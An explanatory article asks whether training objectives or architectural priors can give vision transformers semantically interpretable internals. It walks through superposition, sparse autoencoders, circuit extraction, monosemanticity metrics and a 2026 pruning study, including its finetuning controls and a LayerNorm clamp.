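# Can training objectives or architecture give vision transformers semantic structure by design?

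## What does it mean to build interpretability into a vision transformer?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and updates the tokens through a stack of layers until it can classify or describe the image. ViTs do this well, but the individual units inside a trained ViT rarely correspond to anything a person could name. Most researchers who want to understand a ViT analyse it after training. Others try *interpretability by design*, which means changing how they build or train the model so that its internals are easier to understand. They hope to produce *semantic structure*, meaning internal organisation that matches distinctions people make, such as single concepts, objects and their parts, or categories.

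The question of whether training objectives or architecture can give vision transformers semantic structure comes from a study of pruning, the removal of weights from a trained network. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed most of the weights from trained ViTs and found that their decisions were no simpler afterwards. Zhang ended the first version, from March 2026, by suggesting that training objectives or architectural priors that encourage semantic structure may be needed instead. In the current version, Zhang proposes but does not test a narrower hypothesis, that training can organise a computation around sparsity or modularity, whereas pruning only removes weights from a computation that ordinary training has already organised.

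### One image on its way through the network

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT). With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, the smallest model in the paper divides a 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a zebra into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch holds 768 colour values (16 × 16 × 3), and a learned linear map turns them into a token, which in this model also happens to have 768 numbers. The network adds a learned vector to each token to mark its position, and puts an extra token, called CLS (short for "classification"), at the front of the sequence. The CLS token starts out the same for every image and has to gather the information the classifier will need.

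The 197 tokens then pass through 12 layers, each made of an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP works on each token separately, expanding its 768 numbers to 3,072 hidden units, applying a nonlinear function to each unit, and shrinking the result back to 768. Neither block overwrites the token. Each adds its output to what was there:

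z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z_next = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

where LN is a normalisation step that rescales the numbers. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, write the final CLS token out as its starting value plus everything that the attention blocks and MLPs added to it along the way. The sum lets an analyst ask how much any one component contributed directly. It does not settle what caused what, because the output of a late block depends on what the earlier ones wrote.

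In this model, the attention in each layer is split into 12 parallel *heads*. A head's attention pattern sets how much information flows from each token to every other token, and a separate matrix determines which information flows. In an example from Gentile and colleagues, the pattern connects an apple patch to the CLS token, and the matrix reads "redness" from the patch and writes it into the CLS token. With the zebra, a head might carry stripes from the flank. Some heads specialise recognisably. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) matches heads with text descriptions. One head's best matches include a charcoal gray color and an image with a red color, and another's include an image with dogs and an image with cats.

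After the last layer, a linear classifier turns the CLS token into one score per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. The model has 144 heads, 36,864 hidden MLP units and 86 million parameters. The architecture doesn't assign any of them to a particular concept, such as zebras or stripes.

### Three common kinds of training

In supervised training, people label each image with a class, and training raises the model's score for that class. The largest dataset that Dosovitskiy and colleagues used had 303 million images in 18,000 classes.

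Image-text matching replaces the labels with captions. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Its image encoder (a ViT in several versions) and text encoder learn to give matching pairs similar vectors and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. To classify the zebra, CLIP encodes the class names as text and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's.

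Self-supervision needs no labels or captions. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced DINO, in which a student network receives one altered view of an image and learns to predict a teacher network's output for another view. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's weights.

All three objectives score only the network's final output, so any order among the units in between is a by-product. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) identifies this as the root cause of the difficulty in explaining language models after training, because standard training optimises prediction without creating explanatory variables that the prediction has to go through. The same diagnosis largely applies to ViTs.

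### Neurons, features and circuits

A *neuron* is a single unit, such as one of the 3,072 hidden units in an MLP. A *feature* is a property that the network encodes, which interpretability researchers usually picture as a direction in activation space. For the zebra photograph, the features might include stripes, a four-legged body and dry grass.

Features in a vision transformer often don't have their own neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a neuron in CLIP's vision transformer that responds to a range of objects from cellphones to rulers. Such a neuron is called *polysemantic*, while a *monosemantic* neuron responds to a single concept. If a neuron responds to both zebra stripes and piano keys, we can't tell from its activity alone which of the two is in the picture.

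One common explanation is *superposition*, the storing of more features than there are neurons, as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in very small networks. It works when features are rare, as an example with one neuron shows. Suppose the neuron's value is h = s − k, where s is the amount of stripes in an image and k is the amount of piano keys, both zero in most images. A zebra makes h positive and a piano makes it negative, so max(0, h) recovers s and max(0, −h) recovers k. Errors occur only in the few images that contain both, and are called *interference*. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as the two features get rarer, a decoder with this cut-off at zero recovers both almost perfectly, while any purely linear decoder misses at least half of the variance of each. So a network with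 nonlinear layers can gain from sharing neurons, and training for accuracy alone does not discourage it.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation produces them too. If a network has two neurons for two features, stripes (s) and keys (k), one neuron can hold s + k and the other s − k. The feature directions are still at right angles and both values are easy to recover, yet each neuron responds to both features. A network designer can address superposition by adding units, reducing the number of features, or tolerating some overlap. A rotation requires only something that makes features line up with individual neurons, which *Toy Models of Superposition* calls a privileged basis. The toy networks are tiny, however, and the paper says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

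The standard tool for pulling mixed features apart is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes an activation vector v, computes a longer list of units φ(v), most of them zero, and rebuilds v from those few. In its simplest form, training minimises

‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖φ(v)‖₁

where v̂ is the rebuilt vector, the second term is the sum of the units' activations, and λ sets how heavily that sum counts. On the zebra photograph, one would hope to find a stripes unit active and a piano unit silent. In the CLIP experiments, one SAE unit responded to parrots, and the best SAE units were far more focused on one concept than the best original neurons. That remained true when the SAE had no more units than the layer it was trained on. This is an encouraging detail for interpretability by design, since it suggests that an objective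 that rewards sparsity can separate concepts without extra room. But an SAE only has to rebuild activations. A ViT under a similar pressure would have to go on recognising zebras. And SAE results need care in themselves: Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

A *circuit* is a part of the network that suffices for some behaviour. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, find circuits for single classes by pairing each clean image with a corrupted copy in which an inpainting model has replaced the object with plausible background. For the zebra class, they would run the ViT on both versions, then replace the clean signal with the corrupted one in each connection between heads and MLPs, one at a time. If the zebra score barely falls, they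 remove the connection. The remaining connections form the circuit, which is *faithful* if the model, restricted to it, performs the task nearly as well as before. Zhang's *class circuits* consist of nodes instead of connections. Each is a small set of the model's activations that still reproduces its decision about one class when every other node is set to its average. Neither method explains what the parts of a circuit stand for, since even a small and faithful zebra circuit could consist entirely of polysemantic neurons.

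### After training, before it, and in between

SAEs and circuit discovery are *post-hoc* methods, meaning they start from a trained model. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) classifies all of mechanistic interpretability, the reverse-engineering of a network's computations, as post-hoc, and contrasts it with models that are transparent by construction, such as decision trees. Pruning a trained ViT is also post-hoc, even though it alters the model.

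Design has two main levers. A *training objective* is the quantity that training minimises, and a designer can add a term to it:

total loss = task loss + λ × structure penalty

The penalty might increase with the number of active units, or with the amount of attention that falls outside an object. The weight λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and structure. Training may also lower the penalty in a way the designer did not intend.

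An *architectural prior* is a constraint in a model's layers that favours some solutions over others. In a convolutional network (CNN), for example, every layer combines neighbouring pixels and treats all positions alike. A ViT has very little of this. As Dosovitskiy and colleagues note, its position vectors initially carry no information about where patches lie in two dimensions, so it must learn all spatial relations between patches from scratch. When trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images without strong regularisation, their ViTs scored a few percentage points below comparable CNNs. With 14 to 300 million images, the ViTs matched or beat the CNNs. More data made up for the missing prior because both improve accuracy. Priors may still matter for interpretability, since there is no comparable reason to expect more data to make neurons easier to name.

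Some designs change both the architecture and the training objective. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) describes IA-ViT, which adds an "interpreter" module to a ViT. The classifier uses the CLS token, while the interpreter uses the patch tokens to make its own prediction and produce an attention map showing which parts of the image mattered. The loss has one term for accuracy, one that brings the interpreter's prediction closer to the classifier's, and one that brings their attention patterns closer together. According to Mondal and Jagtap, the interpreter's maps do much better than post-hoc ones on tests that delete or insert the marked pixels. However, the final classification never passes through the interpreter, so the two are trained to agree but the architecture doesn't force them to.

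Fine-tuning a trained model for interpretability lies between post-hoc analysis and design from scratch. *B-cosification* (2024) is the clearest example. It converts pretrained CNNs and ViTs, including CLIP, into models with redesigned layers whose computation is easier to trace back to the image, then trains them briefly to recover their performance. This is cheaper than training from scratch, which few groups can afford for a model like CLIP. However, the converted model inherits representations organised by ordinary training, which could limit what fine-tuning achieves if Zhang's hypothesis is right.

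Post-hoc tools are still useful when structure is built into a model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends them for stress-testing models that are supposed to be interpretable already.

### The older argument for design

The case for building interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones is older than the ViT. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018; final version 2019) argued that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would be the model. Even an explanation that matches every prediction can rest on different reasons from the model's. In Rudin's vision example, heatmaps of the pixels that mattered for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" looked essentially the same on the same photograph. Such a heatmap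 shows which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

Rudin also called the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Rudin argued that a dataset usually permits many models of about equal accuracy, and that such a large set probably contains an interpretable one. Rudin conceded that this model may be hard to find by optimisation, which is most of the difficulty for a ViT. The best evidence came from tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age and prior arrests. For images, Rudin pointed to networks with a prototype layer, which compare parts of a bird with learned examples ("this looks like that") and were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. *Birds look like cars*, an adversarial study from 2025, disputes that prototype networks are interpretable and concludes that they are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable".

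### Four meanings of "semantic structure"

Part of the dispute arises because "interpretable" can refer to several kinds of structure, at least four in the case of ViTs. The zebra photograph illustrates how they differ.

A unit can stand for one concept. There is a stripes neuron, say, and it responds to stripes and to nothing else.

A vision transformer's activity can be confined to objects or their parts. In an image of a zebra, for example, an attention map might cover the animal and stop at its outline, whether or not any unit represents the concept "zebra". The DINO paper reports finding such maps in self-supervised ViTs but not in supervised ones.

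The whole representation can be arranged by human categories, so that the vector for a zebra photograph lies close to those of other zebras, fairly close to those of horses, and far from those of pianos.

Finally, a model can base its decisions on named concepts. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts attributes that people have chosen, then computes the class from them. *Context-Aware Interpretable Representations for Retrieval and Graph Convolutional Network Classification* (2026) gives wing colour as an example of such an attribute for birds, but objects that the approach assumes words exist for every visual feature that matters. For the zebra, the attributes might be "striped" and "hoofed", and switching "striped" off by hand would change the class scores.

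A design can have one of these properties without the others. Arrangement by category depends on distances between vectors, and rotating the whole space preserves those distances but changes what individual neurons respond to. CLIP places images near their class names well enough to classify them, yet one of its neurons responds to both cellphones and rulers. Prototype layers point to definite regions of an image, but *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis* (2025) notes that the parts they learn sometimes fail to match how people perceive a concept. A monosemantic SAE unit may play no part in the decision, since, as Shi and colleagues observe, the network need not use a feature that is easy to describe in words. A bottleneck guarantees that the class score depends on a unit labeled "striped", but that unit could be responding to the grass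 in the image rather than to stripes.

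## How can one tell whether a representation has semantic structure?

A person can look at the images that activate a unit and judge whether they have anything in common. Even a small ViT has tens of thousands of units, though, so researchers mostly rely on automatic measures. Each measure scores a unit against some standard of meaning, usually the class labels of a dataset, a larger vocabulary of annotated concepts, or the similarities computed by another neural network.

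### Class labels

Labels are the cheapest standard, because the dataset already has them. Zhang uses two label-based measures. The first, *class discriminability*, builds on AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For zebras, a unit's AUROC is the probability that a random zebra image activates it more strongly than a random image of something else, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Zhang then takes

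D = max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

so that a unit that reliably goes quiet for zebras scores as well as one that fires for them.

The second is *label entropy*. If P(c) is the share of a unit's activation that falls on images of class c, then

H = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

The entropy of a unit's activation across classes is 0 if all the activation falls on one class and log 1000 ≈ 6.91 if it is spread evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In the unpruned ViT that Zhang studied, the units that mattered most for a class had an average discriminability of 0.853 and an average entropy of 3.23, which corresponds to an even spread over about 25 classes.

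*MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses *class purity*. It takes all the images that activate a unit, however weakly, and finds the most common class among them. Binary purity is that class's share of the images, and weighted purity is its share of the unit's total activation.

These measures can disagree sharply. The table scores four imaginary units on a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size.

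| The unit fires on | AUROC for zebras | Label entropy | Binary purity | Weighted purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every zebra image, equally | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| every image of ten striped classes, equally | 0.995 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 40% of zebra images, equally | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| every zebra image, and everything else at 1% strength | 1.00 | 6.58 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

The unit for striped texture responds to a single, easily named concept, but entropy and purity make it look polysemantic because the dataset has no "striped" class. AUROC errs in the other direction. It gives the unit a nearly perfect score as a zebra detector, and would give it an equally good score as a tiger detector, because 990 of the 999 other classes have no stripes.

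AUROC also penalises narrow units, such as one that fires only on close-ups of zebra heads. This may partly explain why SAE features in Zhang's unpruned model had lower discriminability (0.687) than its neurons, although Zhang also selected the two differently, choosing neurons by their estimated effect on the class score and SAE features by their average activation.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues acknowledge that purity inherits the biases of ImageNet's labels. They use it to compare models, not as an absolute measure of monosemanticity.

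### A vocabulary of annotated concepts

A stripes unit can get credit if the standard includes textures. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a dataset called Broden with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them drawn pixel by pixel. Their method, *network dissection*, treats each unit of a CNN as if it were trying to outline each concept. It finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions, marks the regions above that level, and compares them with the regions that people labelled. The score is *intersection over union* (IoU):

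IoU = area in both regions / area in either region

with both areas summed over the dataset. If a zebra covers 40 patches of a photograph and a unit marks 30 patches, 24 of them on the zebra, the IoU for that photograph is 24 / (40 + 30 − 24), or about 0.52.

IoU penalises a concept for being too broad as well as too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) illustrates this with a neuron that fires only on pets. The concept "pet" has an IoU of 1, while "animal" scores lower because the neuron doesn't fire on other animals. A score that measured only the share of the neuron's activity that a concept covers would rate the two equally, because every pet is an animal.

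Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector if its IoU with some concept exceeds 0.04, and they score a layer by the number of different concepts it detects. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this threshold is surprisingly low and that only a small fraction of units pass it, even in the network rated most interpretable. The threshold is lenient, since a unit's region and a concept's region of the same size need to overlap by only about 8% to pass. But a high IoU is sometimes impossible, because a unit that is allowed to mark only 0.5% of the image area can't score much above 0.05 on a concept that covers 10% of it. Bau and colleagues also report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. The method is therefore more trustworthy for comparing networks than for deciding whether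 a particular unit detects lamps.

Human raters also checked the labels. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early CNN, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable units, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns such layers detect. A unit that responds to a concept missing from Broden's vocabulary scores badly even if it responds to nothing else.

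In the paper's most instructive experiment, Bau and colleagues used a random rotation to mix the 256 units of that last layer. The number of detected concepts fell by 80%, even though a next layer that undid the rotation would produce exactly the same outputs. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure whether individual units have meanings, and a designer who wants nameable units has to measure that separately.

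Researchers also use IoU without any units, by comparing an attention map with the outline of an object.

### Another network as the judge

A third family of measures uses no labels. If a unit stands for one concept, the images that activate it should resemble each other, and a frozen image encoder can measure how similar they are. The encoder turns each image into a vector, and the similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

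The simplest version is *Clarity*, from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025). It is the average similarity between all pairs of the images that activate a unit most strongly, each cropped to the relevant part. In user studies with more than 200 participants, scores of this kind had a correlation above 0.74 with human judgments. Measured by Clarity, ViTs had less interpretable units than ResNets, a family of CNNs. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that this is because ResNets pass activations through ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, while ViTs often don't. They also note that Clarity is low for abstract concepts, whose examples seem unrelated at first glance.

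Clarity now refers to more than one procedure. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) computes it over all the images that activate a feature above a tiny threshold, weights them equally, and uses the original CLIP to score them. On ImageNet, the four models it compares score between 0.519 and 0.559, which is 0.034 to 0.074 above the baseline of 0.485 for the dataset itself.

*MonoScore* uses every image but gives more weight to those that activate the unit strongly. Pach, Karthik and colleagues introduced it in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They first rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest in the dataset becomes 0 and the highest 1. If aₙ is the rescaled activation on image n, and sₙₘ is the similarity of images n and m, then

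MonoScore = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images.

Suppose four images have activations 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0. The first two show zebras and have a similarity of 0.9. The third shows a piano and has a similarity of 0.2 to each zebra image. The fourth has no effect because every pair that includes it has a weight of zero.

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
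|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra 1 and zebra 2 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Zebra 1 and piano | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Zebra 2 and piano | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.70 | | 0.90 |

The score is 0.90/1.70, or about 0.53. If the unit's response to the piano falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the score rises to 0.756/0.98, or about 0.77. The images are the same, but the unit now responds only weakly to the odd one out.

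### Does MonoScore agree with people?

Pach and colleagues tested this on Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid tasks. For each question, participants saw two grids, each showing the 16 images that most strongly activated one unit, and answered "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" The units came from the last layer of CLIP and from SAEs trained on CLIP and on SigLIP, a similar model. The study had 71 participants and 1,000 questions, each decided by a majority of three people.

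The majority picked the unit with the higher MonoScore in 82.8% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. Small score differences between two models' units are therefore hard for people to see, though an average over thousands of units could still reveal a real difference.

The user study is limited because participants saw only the 16 images that activated each unit most strongly. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show an SAE unit whose strongest images are all about polar bears and ice, while its weaker ones include sports and food. Judged by its top 16 images alone, this unit would seem to represent a single concept. MonoScore includes the weaker images, but the user study didn't test whether it weights them as a person would.

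Pach and colleagues then used the score, computed with the self-supervised ViT DINOv2, to compare CLIP's own neurons with SAE units. The best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01. The best unit of an SAE with no more units than the layer scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. The best units of larger SAEs reached 1.00. But the average scores across all units were much lower, between 0.12 and 0.23 for SAEs on the last layer. A perfect score is also easiest for a unit that fires on just a few near-identical images.

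Greater sparsity raised the scores further overall, but the SAE reproduced less of the variance in CLIP's activations. It reproduced 74.9% when it could use about 50 active units per image and 31.3% when it could use only one. An SAE can therefore have a high MonoScore while leaving out most of what the model represents.

The contrast between 0.01 and 0.8 probably overstates the difference between neurons and SAE units because of the rescaling step. CLIP's original neurons take negative as well as positive values. For example, a neuron might give 1 for ten zebra images, −1 for one other image, and 0 for the remaining 989. Rescaling turns those zeros into 0.5, so nearly every pair of unrelated images carries some weight. The zebra pairs get less than 0.04% of the total weight, and the score is close to the average similarity of random images. An SAE unit that gives 1 for the same ten zebras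 and 0 for every other image would keep its zeros after rescaling, so its score would depend only on the zebras. The published figures fit this explanation, since the best and the worst original neurons both score 0.01. SAE units may well be purer, because the example images do show original neurons that mix unrelated things, but the gap in scores doesn't reliably measure how much purer they are.

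### What the judge can't see

The scores also depend on which encoder is used to compute them. According to an appendix to the same study, CLIP's original neurons average about 0.01 with DINOv2 and about 0.48 with CLIP. The scale also differs between encoders. When two units' scores differed by 0.2 to 0.3, people agreed with the DINOv2 ranking 71% of the time and with the CLIP ranking 93% of the time. A MonoScore is therefore close to meaningless unless the encoder is named, and scores from papers that use different encoders can't be compared directly.

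The same caution applies when comparing kinds of data. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) reports scores of 0.492 for vision and 0.869 for language in one layer, and concludes that monosemantic concepts are harder to learn in vision. That may be true, but the gap is hard to interpret unless unrelated images and unrelated texts have similar baseline scores. The paper also observes, more directly, that an SAE feature for an object can fire on unrelated patches that share only low-level features with the object. A score that compares whole images would not detect this if every image contained the object.

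An encoder can misjudge meaning in two ways. It may fail to capture the feature a unit responds to. If it arranges images mainly by object, a zebra, a tiger and a striped shirt lie far apart, and a unit that detects stripes perfectly gets a low score. Clarity's cropping reduces this problem by removing some of the shirt's wearer and the zebra's savanna, though Dreyer and colleagues had to approximate the crops for ViTs. An encoder may also treat features as equivalent when the model has to distinguish them. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of the stripes of a zebra and a boarfish, which are similar in meaning but could work very differently in a model that has to tell the two animals apart.

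The risk is greatest when the encoder that scores the units is closely related to the model under study, as when CLIP scores units trained on CLIP's activations, because the two may make the same errors. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) criticises MonoScore's dependence on an external encoder and proposes a score that needs neither an encoder nor labels. This score avoids the external encoder's errors, but it is no longer tied to any outside standard of similarity.

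Different measures can also give conflicting results for the same SAEs. In the experiments of Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, a plain ReLU SAE on CLIP had a binary purity of 0.002, against 0.144 for a type that limits the number of active units. Their MonoScores were similar, at 0.456 and 0.437. One would expect the plain SAE's low purity if its units fire faintly on images of almost every class, like the last unit in the first table.

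A high average score also does not show that a set of units covers many concepts. A hundred copies of one good parrot unit would score as well as a hundred equally good units for different concepts. Network dissection guards against this by counting distinct concepts. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports MonoScore alongside other measures, including one that detects near-duplicate directions.

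### Units that play no part in the decision

These measures all describe when a unit is active, but they don't show that its activity matters. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* raises this objection against network dissection.

One remedy is to select units by their influence first. Zhang scores only the 50 MLP units with the largest estimated effect on a class. The estimate multiplies the difference between a unit's activation and its average activation by the sensitivity of the class score to that unit. Another remedy is to change a unit's activation and observe the output. Pach and colleagues connected an SAE to the vision encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and increased the activation of one unit at a time. The unit's concept appeared in 48.7% of the answers. Some units that detected a feature well had no clear effect, and increasing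 a unit for golden retrievers could make the model mention dogs of any kind.

Even a correct label on an influential unit may describe only part of the computation. Dreyer and colleagues examined a CNN that diagnoses skin cancer and found units for rulers, plasters and reddened skin, none of which should affect a diagnosis. After they removed 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer, the model remained highly sensitive to these artefacts. Adding a red tint still cut its accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%. Retraining the model on images with artificial artefacts reduced this sensitivity much more.

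### Sparsity, small circuits and tidy heatmaps

Some papers offer simpler evidence of interpretability, such as the number of active units, the size of a circuit or the look of a heatmap. But a representation can be sparse without having semantic structure. If each training image were randomly assigned to one of 1,000 units, and only that unit fired when the image appeared, the code would be as sparse as possible. Yet each unit would respond to a random set of images, and its MonoScore would be no better than chance.

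Circuit size also does not show what the parts respond to, and it depends on how the circuit is extracted. In Zhang's experiments, pruned models could appear to have smaller circuits if the extraction method let the network's normalisation layers amplify the few nodes that remained.

Heatmaps at least have their own test, *deletion*, which removes pixels in the order the map ranks them and records how quickly the model loses confidence in its prediction. A quick loss counts in the map's favour. But a fragile model loses confidence whichever pixels are removed, so Zhang compares each map's result with that of removing pixels from the same image in random order. A map that beats the random order identifies pixels that matter to the prediction, but as Rudin points out with the husky and the flute, it doesn't show how the model uses them.

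## Why is pruning a trained model not enough?

Pruning sets some of a trained network's weights to zero, usually to save memory or computation. It also interests interpretability researchers because a network with fewer connections should be easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models whose weights were mostly zero and found circuits whose parts often matched natural concepts. Pruning an existing model takes much less computation than training a sparse one, and Zhang tested whether it brings similar benefits to a ViT.

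### How pruning chooses weights

Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, removes the weights closest to zero. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced an alternative called Wanda in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. It also takes into account how strong a signal each weight carries. The score of the weight from input j to output i is

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

where ‖X_j‖₂ measures the size of input j over a set of sample data. Suppose a unit has two incoming weights, 0.1 and 0.5, and the inputs they carry typically have sizes 10 and 1. Magnitude pruning would remove the 0.1, even though that connection contributes 1.0 to the unit and the other only 0.5. Wanda would remove the 0.5. It compares only weights that feed the same output, and removes the same share from each output.

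Neither method uses information about what a unit responds to. In the ViT that Zhang pruned, each hidden MLP unit has 768 incoming weights, and Wanda keeps 230 of them when it removes 70%. If strong weights make a unit respond to both zebra stripes and piano keys, those 230 can easily include both sets. By contrast, Gao and colleagues' training method left each neuron with only a few connections.

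### The March 2026 version

Zhang pruned DeiT-III B/16, a 12-layer ViT trained on ImageNet labels, and then finetuned it for two passes through the training images to recover accuracy. With 70% of its weights removed, the model classified 80.4% of images correctly, down from 83.7%. With 90% removed, accuracy fell to 61.5%, so Zhang focused on the model with 70% removed.

The largest effect was on class circuits, which Zhang extracted for 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The method attaches a switch to every node and trains the switches, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimise

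task loss + λ × number of nodes left on

A node that is off outputs its average activation. The circuits used 32.4% of the edges (connections between nodes) in the original model and 12.9% in the pruned model, about 2.5 times fewer.

However, the circuits shrank less than the network as a whole, which had lost 70% of its weights, a 3.3-fold reduction. The circuits also used more of the nodes, 41.6% instead of 29.0%. Zhang called this "representation spreading" and suggested that units with fewer connections can each do less, so more of them are needed.

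The other measures did not consistently improve. Neurons were about as selective for classes as before, SAE features were not reliably purer, and heatmaps were not reliably more faithful. Zhang concluded that sparse weights alone do not make a ViT easier to understand.

### Was it the pruning or the finetuning?

In the March figures, removing the first 10% of the weights changed several measures more than removing the next 60%, even though the first weights removed should matter least. The share of nodes in a circuit rose from 29.0% to 36.4% at 10% sparsity, then to 41.6% at 70%. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points at the first step and by only 1.1 more after that.

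The likely reason is that every pruned model had been finetuned for two epochs and the original had not. In the third version, from November 2026, Zhang added the missing control, a copy of the original model finetuned the same way but not pruned.

| | Original | Finetuned only | Pruned to 70%, then finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 83.7% | 81.6% | 80.4% |
| Neuron discriminability (higher is better) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
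| Neuron label entropy (lower is better) | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.39 |
| Variance reproduced by the SAE | 99.3% | 96.1% | 94.1% |
| Insertion score of heatmaps | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.662 |
| Insertion score divided by confidence | 0.770 | 0.790 | 0.766 |

The pruned model's neurons seem worse at telling classes apart than the original model's, but slightly better than the finetuned control's. Most of the change from the original came from finetuning. The effect of pruning itself isn't stable, since in a second ViT, DeiT-B, pruning lowered discriminability relative to the finetuned control.

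Zhang also tried recovering the pruned model by *distillation*, which trains it to reproduce the original model's output probabilities instead of the labels. The original already matches its own outputs, so it serves as the control. After distillation, the 70% model's neurons had a discriminability of 0.818, below the original's 0.853. Their label entropy rose from 3.23 to 3.55, equivalent to an even spread over about 35 classes instead of 25. Pruning therefore made neurons slightly better or slightly worse depending on the model and the recovery method, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it uncovers cleaner units.

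The heatmap figures have a similar explanation. An insertion score is the model's average confidence as pixels are added to a blank image in the order the heatmap ranks them. Finetuning alone raises this score from 0.599 to 0.708, although the March version attributed the improved scores at low sparsity to a mild regularising effect of pruning. Finetuning also raises the model's average confidence in its predictions from 0.78 to 0.89, and when the scores are divided by confidence, the three models score nearly the same.

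Pruning did change one property, making the connections within MLP blocks more modular. Zhang treated each MLP block as a graph, split its nodes into 12 clusters, and measured the share of each cluster's connection weight that leads outside it. The *modularity gap* is how far the sum of these shares, at most 12, falls below its value for randomly shuffled weights. The average gap was 0.27 in both the original and the finetuned models, 0.54 at 70% sparsity and 1.03 at 90%. Here the modularity was a by-product of removing weights, but a training loss can encourage it directly.

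The extra modularity at 70% sparsity seems to come from which connections survive. When the shuffling keeps the surviving positions fixed, the gap shrinks to 0.33, which is also the gap at 10% sparsity. The extra modularity did not come with more selective neurons or smaller circuits.

### How to compare two models' circuits

Most of the "representation spreading" disappeared in the November version as well. The original model's circuits now used 15.0% of the nodes and the 70% model's used 15.8%, a difference of about 560 nodes out of 74,160. The 70% model differed from the finetuned control by only 0.58 percentage points. The comparison changed so much partly because Zhang had found several ways circuit extraction can give misleading results.

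The most important problem with pruning involves LayerNorm, the normalisation step before each attention block and MLP, which divides a token's numbers by their standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 in the full model, and a node that detects stripes contributes 0.4. After normalisation, the contribution is 0.2. If pruning replaces most other nodes with their averages and the standard deviation drops to 0.5, the same contribution becomes 0.8, four times as large as in the full model. A few nodes can then have the effect of many, so the circuit looks smaller than it should.

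Zhang's remedy, the *LayerNorm clamp*, divides by whichever is larger, the full model's standard deviation or the circuit's own:

divisor = max(s_full, s_circuit)

In the example, the contribution stays at 0.2. Using the full model's value every time made some divisions overflow and caused nine circuits to collapse to nothing.

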